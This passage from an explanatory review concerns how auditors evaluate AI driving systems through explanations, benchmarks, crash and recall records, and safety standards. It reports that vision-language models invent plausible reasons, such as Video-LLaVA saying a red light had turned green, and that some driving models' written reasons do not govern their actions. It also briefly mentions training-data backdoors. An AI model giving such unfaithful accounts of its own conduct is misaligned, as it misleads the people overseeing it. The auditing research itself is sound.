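An experiment in the same paper shows why a generated account is a poor substitute for such a log. The researchers gave Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, six recorded driving scenes lasting 4 to 12 seconds. It correctly answered ordinary questions about three of them. The researchers then asked misleading questions about two others. In one, a car was turning right, but when they asked why it was turning left, the model answered that it was avoiding oncoming traffic. In response to another leading question, the model mentioned a red traffic light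 in a scene that had none.

In the sixth scene, the car drove through a red light. Video-LLaVA's explanation was that the light had turned green. A developer who trusted this explanation would have missed a serious fault.

Six hand-picked scenes can't show how often this happens. More fundamentally, Video-LLaVA received only the video and had no connection to the software driving the car, so even its correct answers were guesses about why that software had acted. Atakishiyev and colleagues recommend training such models on misleading questions and having them give no answer rather than invent one. That would make the descriptions more accurate but would not give the model access to the causes of the car's decisions.

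Atakishiyev and colleagues also discuss a study by Cui and colleagues that examined the driving model itself, which had learned to follow another car. Shapley values showed that the model's decisions depended mainly on its own car's speed, the other car's speed and the distance between them. Two other inputs, which appear to be the cars' sideways speeds, had little effect, and Atakishiyev's group concludes that developers could remove them.

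Deleting an input because it has a low Shapley value could be a mistake. An input that barely changes in the data gets a low value even if the model would respond strongly to a large change. Sideways speed, for example, probably changes little while one car follows another, but it matters a great deal when the car in front swerves. A developer should test the model on swerving cars before deleting this input.

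### Equally accurate models with different explanations

An outside auditor who receives an explanation of one model may want to know how far it applies to others. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured how much explanations differ between models of similar accuracy. The researchers use each model to identify which object caused the car's action, not to drive the car. Each model takes a simplified description of a street scene, such as "pedestrian, close, approaching".

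The researchers trained 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together, and 100 models built from decision trees. Within each type, the models differed only in the random choices made during training. The researchers kept those that performed at least 95% as well as the best, which left 32 networks and all 100 tree models. For each scene, they used SHAP to rank more than 40 input features by importance.

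They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / ( m²(n³ − n) )

Here m is the number of models and n is the number of features. Each feature's total is the sum of the ranks the models gave it, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If two models rank three features identically, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and W is 1. If the models rank them in opposite orders, every total is 4 and W is 0.

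W averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks. A standard conversion gives an average correlation between two models' rankings of about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks. Knowing how one network ranked the features would therefore barely help predict how another ranked them.

When the researchers counted only correct predictions, W rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. The networks' increase may not be real, because W tends to be higher when there are fewer models to compare. If only one network gets a scene right, W is automatically 1, which could explain the perfect agreement the paper reports in some scenes.

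Spieker and colleagues found it reassuring that the models agreed more on which features were most important, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.6 and 0.9 (0 means chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the paper's description implies that they set chance agreement at one half, which is far too low when nearly every feature is unimportant. Two tree models that disagree about which of 42 features is most important would still get a kappa of (40/42 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.90, because they agree that the other 40 are not the most important.

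The explanations could all be correct even though they disagree, because the models may use different features, just as models f and g in the crosswalk example braked for different reasons. Some of the disagreement may also be noise in SHAP's estimates, which the researchers could have measured by running SHAP twice on the same model.

An auditor should treat an explanation as evidence only about the trained model it came from. If the company retrains the model, she needs a new explanation, even if the accuracy hasn't changed. She also can't rely on an explanation of a research copy when the car runs a different version.

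An auditor can use differences between models to choose tests. If a cyclist's distance is the most important feature in some models and direction of travel is the most important in others, she can create scenes in which a distant cyclist is approaching and a nearby one is riding away. The audited model's decisions in these scenes would show which feature influences it more.

### Plausible answers without a picture

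A model that answers in writing can do so without using the camera image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that tests for this with 20,498 multiple-choice and open-ended question-answer pairs about driving scenes. The researchers tested 12 vision-language models on the original images, on images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog, darkness and camera failure, and on completely black images.

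The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what objects in the scene were doing. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Original image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

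The first three models did about as well without a picture. One reason is that each question included the camera's name and the object's position in the image, which is often enough to guess whether a car is turning or going straight. People scored 93.3% on the original images, so the models weren't using a lot of the information in the pictures. The last three models did much worse on black images, but an auditor couldn't tell from the first column alone which models relied on the picture.

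Open-ended answers also received similar grades with and without the original images. Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded them out of 100 using a detailed set of criteria. GPT-4o's answers about what the car should do scored 75.8 with the original images and 73.2 with black ones. General advice such as keeping a safe distance is reasonable in most scenes, so it can earn a good grade without describing the specific scene.

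The models rarely mentioned that an image was damaged unless the question did. When the question mentioned the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy in dark scenes fell by 13 percentage points. Xie and colleagues found that models given such a hint answered more often that they could not tell. The benchmark counts this answer as wrong, but in a car it would be safer than a confident guess.

These results don't prove that GPT-4o ignored the original images, because it could have got different questions right with and without them. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a later benchmark, USB, that uses 20 kinds of disturbance and scores both the decision and the reasoning. As with planners, blanking the images is an easy first check. If the explanations are equally convincing without a picture, they are not evidence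 that the model has understood the scene.

### Whether the written reason affects the driving

The DriveBench models only answered questions. A model that also drives could write an accurate reason and still choose its path in some other way. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, writing out the reasoning first takes too long, so some designs produce the text and the path separately from the same visual features. In these designs, the text does not directly determine the path.

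In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. On 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often came closer to the human driver's even when the written reasons stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not evidence of better explanations.

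The most direct test is to change the model's stated reason and see whether its planned path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and had the model plan a path from the altered text and the same images. They also tested deleting the reason. Since any change of wording might move the path slightly, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. The table shows the average movement in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

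| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Rewriting ORION's decision affected its path no more than paraphrasing it did, so its written reasons are poor evidence of why it acts. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the content. Yu and colleagues cite another 2026 study, VLADriveBench, that reached the same conclusions about Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION in a driving simulator.

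Manalu and colleagues call the link weak even for Alpamayo-1.5, because rewriting the decision had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since blanking the cameras removes the whole scene. Rewriting the decision still moved the end of the model's path by 2.1 metres on average, which could matter a great deal beside a parked car.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths matched their unaltered reasons. AutoVLA went to the side it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM, but Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The second figure probably overstates the problem, because they judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right. As the trash-bin example shows, a car can nudge left in its lane while the road takes it to the right. Yu and colleagues, whose reviewers took the road into account, found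 that 74% of Alpamayo 1.5's paths matched its reasons, after excluding unreliable reasons.

The much higher rates of disagreement that Wagner and colleagues found came from rare scenarios. An auditor should therefore measure agreement in the kinds of scenes that concern her, using a method that accounts for the road.

Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images. When they erased an object that a model had given as the reason for its path, the new reason no longer mentioned it. This is good evidence that the reasons depend on the images. But the new path did not always follow the new reason, so a model can describe a change in the scene correctly without acting on it.

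Foutter and colleagues saw the same problem when they inserted hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes. In one scene, a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up. They had trained their own model to keep its reasons consistent with the scene and the path, and they report that its reason and path were both correct in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. That is 1.6 times as often, but a difference of about two scenes. More importantly, both models failed in more than nine scenes out of ten.

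In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how closely the models' paths matched a human driver's (r = −0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A correlation across models also can't show whether a particular model plans its path using the reasons it gives.

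Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path didn't change. This seems to conflict with the results of Manalu and colleagues, but the test covered only one scene. A reason may affect the path in some scenes and not in others, so an auditor needs to test many.

### When an explanation adds something to a behavioural test

Explanations are most useful when an auditor doesn't know what to test. Suppose a car stops for a person on a crosswalk, and its written explanation mentions only the crosswalk. An ordinary test would record a pass. But the explanation suggests that the car might not stop for someone crossing mid-block, so the auditor can test that case. It then matters little whether the explanation was faithful, because the new test will show what the car does.

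If she already has a specific question, such as whether a detector misses more children than adults, an explanation usually adds little.

A monitor on the road has to deal with scenes nobody has tested. It can be useful even if the explanations it uses are unfaithful, as long as its alarms predict failures often enough. An auditor can measure that directly by counting missed failures and false alarms, ideally in real traffic as well as in a simulator.

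If a driving model gives a reason that refers to a car that isn't there, or to slowing down when its planned path speeds up, something is wrong with the reason, the path or both. A reason that fits the scene and the path is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the model is sound. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can produce perfectly consistent reasons without using them to choose its actions. An auditor can therefore use explanations to decide where to look for faults, but plausible explanations are not a sufficient reason to pass a model.

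## Deployed vehicles: what crashes, recalls and investigations reveal

Accident reports and recall filings cover the whole car on real roads, including its written rules, its remote staff and sometimes an inattentive person behind the wheel. An auditor can use them to investigate what kind of fault caused a failure. A learned model may have received an input unlike its training data, the designers may have left something out, or a planning rule may have made the car do the wrong thing even though its models worked. The repair depends on the kind of fault, since more training images won't correct a bad rule. In the cases that follow, an unfamiliar image is seldom the whole explanation, and the public record often doesn't identify the cause.

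### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph along a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the car hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had classified her. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a longer sequence than the account Pathiraja and colleagues quote.

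| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
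| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used the classification to predict Herzberg's path. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. An object's earlier positions could correct these predictions, but the software discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but the software lost the record of her movement each time it reclassified her.

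Even with the wrong classification, the car could have stopped before hitting her if the software had correctly predicted the path of the supposed bicycle. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 48 metres from her 2.5 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres by braking within the software's own limits.

When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop within those limits. Uber had also designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, it was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so the software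 sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was doing 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

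The NTSB found that the design of Uber's software "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software resembles model g in the crosswalk example, except that Uber's engineers built in the assumption, rather than a network learning it.

The omission doesn't explain everything, though. According to the same report, the software could predict a mid-block crossing from a person's speed as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this to the missing crosswalk too, but it's unclear how a crosswalk would affect the classifier it describes, which combined lidar, radar and camera data. Herzberg was also wearing a dark coat at night and walking beside a bicycle, and the training data may have included few such people. An engineer could separate these explanations by replaying the scene with a single change, such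 as removing the bicycle or adding a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when that can only make a crash less severe. Fortune (2019) reported the company's claim that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because it concerns the crash Uber's engineers had studied most closely.

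### Cruise and children

In October 2023, California revoked the driverless permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after several incidents that endangered pedestrians. Cruise then suspended driverless service everywhere. In early November, The Intercept reported on the company's internal documents. Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023) repeats its quotation from a safety assessment, which warned that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". Cruise wanted its cars to distinguish children from adults so that they could be more cautious near children, but it was reportedly worried that it had too little data on how children behave. In one test, a car travelling at nearly 30 mph detected a toddler-sized dummy and still hit it. After a simulation, Cruise couldn't rule out that a driverless car "might have struck the child", according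 to Futurism.

There seem to be several faults. The trouble recognising children looks like a learned model failing on an input that was rare in its training data, and it fits the age gap that Li and colleagues found in street images. The lack of extra caution is a design omission. The car had detected the dummy before hitting it, which suggests a fault in prediction or planning. The quotations give no miss rates and don't identify the component that failed in the dummy test, so they aren't enough to work out how much each fault contributed.

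Cruise defended itself against the allegation that it had put children at risk, according to the Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*. The company had promised "a hard look inwards" when explaining why it was suspending service.

The Intercept also reported that Cruise had begun running fewer driverless cars during the day to avoid encountering children, and that a safety memo described this as effective. Reducing daytime driving probably did protect children, but it also improves a company's crash record without improving the model. An auditor who sees a crash record improve therefore needs to know whether the cars still drive in the same places at the same hours.

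In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the injuries were minor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians nearby. A detector's miss rate doesn't measure that caution, because a car may detect every child in view and still drive too fast past a row of parked vans that could hide others.

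### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week at the time, so NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been others.

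Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the problem to an interaction between two parts of the software. One feature keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. Then a new release, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Under the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

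So a planning rule failed because of a change elsewhere in the software, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars failed to detect the buses. The new predictions may well have been more accurate overall. If so, testing the prediction model alone would have shown an improvement. Finding the fault beforehand would have required running the complete software in a scene with a stopped school bus.

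Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, but no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

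The incidents continued after the recall, and by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 in all, according to Education Week (2026). One of these, on 12 January, had a different cause from the one in the recall report. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

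The agent in Michigan made the immediate error, but the system was designed so that one wrong answer could send a correctly stopped car forward. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the car needed a human answer in clear daylight. Its perception model may have had low confidence about the signals, or a rule may have required confirmation. An audit of the models alone would not have covered the agent's role.

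On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that, according to NHTSA's filing, most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the total is confidential. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

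Both statements can be true, and neither includes a rate. If NHTSA had counted 15 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 25 in the next 25 school weeks, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly number would have fallen from about 1.7 to 1. The number per bus encountered would have fallen further if the fleet was growing. Some cars clearly kept passing school buses after the fix, so either it was incomplete or there was at least one other cause, such as the mistaken answer in January.

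Waymo's statement also leaves gaps. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations and the district reported them to the police, so a car that passes a bus without a camera is unlikely to get a citation. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Tesla in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but it is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The software is supposed to check whether its cameras have a clear enough view and warn the driver if they don't. NHTSA (2026) alleges that in poor visibility, this check fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

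NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after identifying four crashes. By March 2026 the total had reached nine, one of them fatal, and NHTSA moved from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to the filing quoted in Briefly's *Teslas full self driving is on the cusp of a recall*. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives sun glare and fog as examples of these conditions.

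In July 2026 the investigation was at the engineering analysis stage, the last before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. That month NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), describes some of them. In one, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla had announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two of its models. NHTSA is also looking into Tesla's 2024 change to the visibility warning, which turned it from red to yellow and removed the sound.

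Low sun and fog are common driving conditions, but images from a nearly blinded camera may still be scarce in the training data. The allegation mainly concerns the check on the cameras, and the filings don't show whether that check is a learned model or a set of fixed thresholds. Either kind of check, like the heatmap alarm ThirdEye, has to balance missed failures against false warnings.

The design decision to remove the radar may have contributed. But radar would have helped only if the software had relied on it more when the cameras' view was reduced. The camera-radar models that Zhou and colleagues tested depended too heavily on their cameras to make that shift.

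Tesla has been working on an update to the visibility check since 2024, following a fatal crash in 2023. NHTSA doesn't know which cars have received the update, which might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

### Floods and construction zones

Two other Waymo recalls show how hard it can be to tell a recognition failure from a planning failure. The first concerns flooded roads, a rare input. According to NHTSA, Waymo's software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something, but the recall notice doesn't explain whether it failed to recognise the water as deep or recognised this and carried on. While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. Like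 Cruise's daytime cutback, these changes kept the cars away from the difficult input.

The second recall, in June 2026, followed incidents in freeway construction zones. Waymo attributes them to the software giving the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The cause could therefore be a planning fault, a recognition failure, or both.

Public records may also overstate how many failures written rules cause, because engineers can find a faulty rule and describe it in a recall report, as Waymo did with the school buses. If a neural network fails to recognise a construction zone, there is no single line of code they can identify as the cause.

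### Why a good average can hide a weakness

According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo reports lower crash rates than human drivers, with 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries, 91% fewer that cause serious injuries and 92% fewer that involve pedestrians. Modest errors in the comparison would not reverse gaps this large. However, the figures are the company's own, and the comparison is fair only if the human drivers were on similar roads in similar conditions, because a car that stays parked in a storm, for example, avoids crashes that human drivers have.

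Even if the figures are exactly right, they are averages over many kinds of situation. If the cars and the human drivers meet these situations equally often, then

R = Σ hₖ × rₖ

where R is the fleet's crash rate divided by the human rate, hₖ is the share of human drivers' crashes that happen in situations of type k, and rₖ is the fleet's crash rate in those situations divided by the human rate in them.

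For pedestrians, Waymo's figure makes R equal to 0.08. If 1% of human drivers' pedestrian crashes happened near stopped school buses, and Waymo's cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers there, those crashes would add 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 to R. The cars could still reach 0.08 by having 94% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers everywhere else. They could even be eight times as dangerous near school buses and still reach 0.08, provided they never hit a pedestrian anywhere else.

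Cumulative figures also combine many versions of the software. The release that caused the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 18 million miles in that time, but it had already driven more than 100 million by July 2025. A cumulative average from that autumn would therefore be based mostly on miles driven without the fault.

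A crash comparison also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one Austin incident, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, but hit nobody.

Waymo's cars may well crash much less often than human drivers overall and still be worse than them around school buses, so the school-bus incidents don't refute Waymo's averages. Human drivers break this law too, as five other vehicles did when they passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do so before it decided on the recall, but the public record doesn't include the same rate for Waymo's cars.

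### What the records leave out

To calculate that rate, an auditor would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met. The 12 citations in Waymo's recall report would mean the cars went wrong at least 1.2% of the time if they had met 1,000 buses, but at least 0.012% if they had met 100,000. The rate for the nine Tesla crashes can't be calculated either, because NHTSA's summary doesn't include how far the cars drove in glare or fog. The counts of school-bus incidents also differ. Reuters reported 19 violations in Austin, Education Week reported 23, and NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the district. They may cover different periods or count different things.

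Much of the evidence also comes from the companies under investigation. NHTSA compiles its list of Tesla crashes from news stories and from reports that companies must file under a federal order. Electrek writes that Tesla may be under-reporting these crashes. When NHTSA investigated Cruise in 2023, it said the total number of relevant pedestrian incidents was unknown. According to 404 Media's *Feds have no idea how many times Cruise driverless cars hit pedestrians*, one of the main reasons was that the public had no easy way to report dangerous driving by a driverless car. The school-bus violations came to light partly because the Austin district's buses carry their own cameras, whereas a wheelchair user or an elderly person at a crossing has nothing similar.

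Data by group is even scarcer. Children appear in these records because the incidents happened near schools and school buses, but there is no count of how often the vehicles encountered children. The filings don't break incidents down by skin tone or disability. The closest is an NTSB remark that a bus in one of the Austin incidents, on 14 January 2026, was serving a special-needs route. Unless crash reports record that a pedestrian was using a wheelchair, they can't show whether a fleet hits wheelchair users more often.

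## Expert judgement and official rules: what an approval has to show

An official who must approve a driving system before it goes into service has no crash or recall record to consult, so she has to rely on test results, the company's documents and expert opinion about whether these are enough.

### What experts think is testable

In March 2022 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, held a two-day online workshop on testing AI in vehicles. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36 people attended and heard 14 talks. Participants wrote questions and answers on virtual sticky notes, then grouped them and agreed on possible answers. A smaller group later reviewed the research on cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness, and published the review as *Testing autonomous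 vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2025).

The 2025 paper describes the workshop as a meeting of 21 academics. The workshop report lists 21 names, but six were organisers, and the 15 speakers included an NTSB crash investigator, a Valeo researcher and staff of two German government agencies. This mix probably suited the subject better than academics alone would have. Neither publication reports a vote, so readers can't tell how many experts held a given view. Fernández Llorca and colleagues acknowledge that expert opinion can be subjective and that they collected no new data.

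One method of testing robustness alters a recorded scene until a model predicts that a vehicle will leave the road, then looks for a real place that resembles the altered scene. The search found such places in Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico, which is evidence that the failures do not depend on impossible inputs. In another example, shifting the observed movements of road users by less than 5 centimetres made a model predict a collision.

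They also warn about a common way of scoring prediction models, which counts only the best of several predicted paths. Suppose a model predicts six paths for a pedestrian. If one is right and the other five go through a wall, the model still gets a perfect score.

In cybersecurity, auditors already have tools for testing models against adversarial inputs, including a software library with 41 attacks. They have no reliable way to find a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data to trigger an error later. Fernández Llorca and colleagues want independent auditors to have white-box access and to repeat the tests after every significant update.

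Transparency is harder to test because it is unclear how a regulator would set a minimum standard for explanations. The workshop gave explanations a narrower use, checking that a car had passed a test for the right reason. In an example from a workshop slide, a dummy pedestrian approaching from the left came off grass that partly covered its legs, while one approaching from the right was on bare asphalt. A car might therefore pass from one side only, but testers can discover that without an explanation by running the test from both sides.

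Fairness drew the fewest questions at the workshop. Experts concluded that there was too little data to assess it, and that standard dummies lack the features of different social groups. By 2025, researchers had added more than 140,000 labels for personal attributes to existing image collections. These labels help test detectors, but track tests of whole cars still use the standard dummies. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a car to react to those dummies and not to pedestrians who look different.

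The publications leave some questions open, though they record no dispute about which of the four requirements can be tested. Nick Reed, a transport consultant, told the workshop that industry and experts had not agreed on how a car should act when breaking a traffic rule would be safer. The 2025 paper describes two ways to audit a system with several AI components, without recommending one over the other. Auditors can test each component before it is combined with the others, or test the whole system first and examine components only if it fails.

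Its sections also differ on whether tests should be secret. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, announces its procedures in advance so that manufacturers can design for them, whereas the cybersecurity section recommends keeping audit tests secret to prevent this. At the workshop, Patrick Seiniger of Germany's highway research institute suggested a sensible compromise of publishing the requirement but choosing the test conditions at random on the day.

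### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, for example when low sun dazzles its camera or its detector often misses children. The older standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by inadequate design or performance. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
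|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | The car reliably stops for people on a lit crosswalk | The developers know that low sun blinds the camera |
| Unknown to the developers | The car would pass an overturned lorry safely, but nobody has tried it | The car would hit someone pushing a bicycle across the road, but nobody has tried it |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They can deal with a known hazard by improving the car or keeping it out of those conditions, but they have to find an unknown one first, which is why they search outside the training data. A failure on an impossible input doesn't change the table. If the search finds a realistic scene in which the car fails, that scene becomes a known hazard, and a successful repair makes it a known safe scenario.

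A search can't show how many unknown hazards remain. Ordinary driving can give a rough idea, using what statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate:

share of future hazards that will be of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of hazardous encounters recorded so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds of hazard that have occurred exactly once. If test cars record 2,000 hazardous encounters, and 40 kinds occur only once, about 2% of future encounters will be of a kind nobody has recorded. The estimate requires a random sample of the driving the car will do, so it can't include results from a deliberate search. It also doesn't show how severe the new hazards will be. Developers therefore need ordinary driving to estimate how often unrecorded kinds of hazard will occur, and deliberate searches to find out what they are.

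### Learned components and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach to AI components. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, specify suitable data, analyse how the component could fall short, test it and monitor it in use. For a pedestrian detector, one requirement might be a maximum miss rate for children at night, at the car's stopping distance. The test data must then include enough children at night to check that rate. The night images that Li and colleagues used contained only 71 children. Even if a detector had found all of them, its true miss rate could still be up to about 4%, by the rule of three.

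UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle and its operation. It requires a safety case, a documented argument supported by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set pass marks for the car's performance.

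A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Suppose a company claims that its car, travelling at 50 km/h, will stop for a child who steps out 30 metres ahead. The smaller claims are that the car detects the child in time, predicts that she will enter its lane and brakes hard enough. The evidence might be detection miss rates for children, simulated crossings and braking tests.

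Each claim also rests on assumptions. A car's braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. Philip Koopman, UL 4600's main author, gave the workshop typical values for μ of 0.75 on dry concrete, 0.2 to 0.25 on snow and 0.1 to 0.15 on ice. At 50 km/h, the braking distance is about 13 metres on dry concrete, at least 39 on snow and at least 65 on ice. The claim is therefore false on snow, however good the detector is. Koopman suggested dividing the operating conditions into small parts, proving safe limits for each, and driving cautiously wherever the company has no such proof.

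The main advantage of a safety case is that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim. Its main weakness is that the company writes it and may leave out a claim it can't support. A safety case can also go out of date. For example, any claim about school buses would have needed new evidence after the software release behind Waymo's school-bus violations.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data and an examination for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15 requires robustness, including measures against adversarial inputs. Developers must also document accuracy for specific groups "on which the system is intended to be used", although it is debatable whether that phrase covers a pedestrian in front of a car.

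These duties do not apply directly to cars. The Act lists vehicle-approval law in Section B of its Annex I. For products in that section, the Commission only has to take the requirements "into account" when it writes new technical rules. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe this as a duty to incorporate the requirements, which is stronger than the Act's wording.

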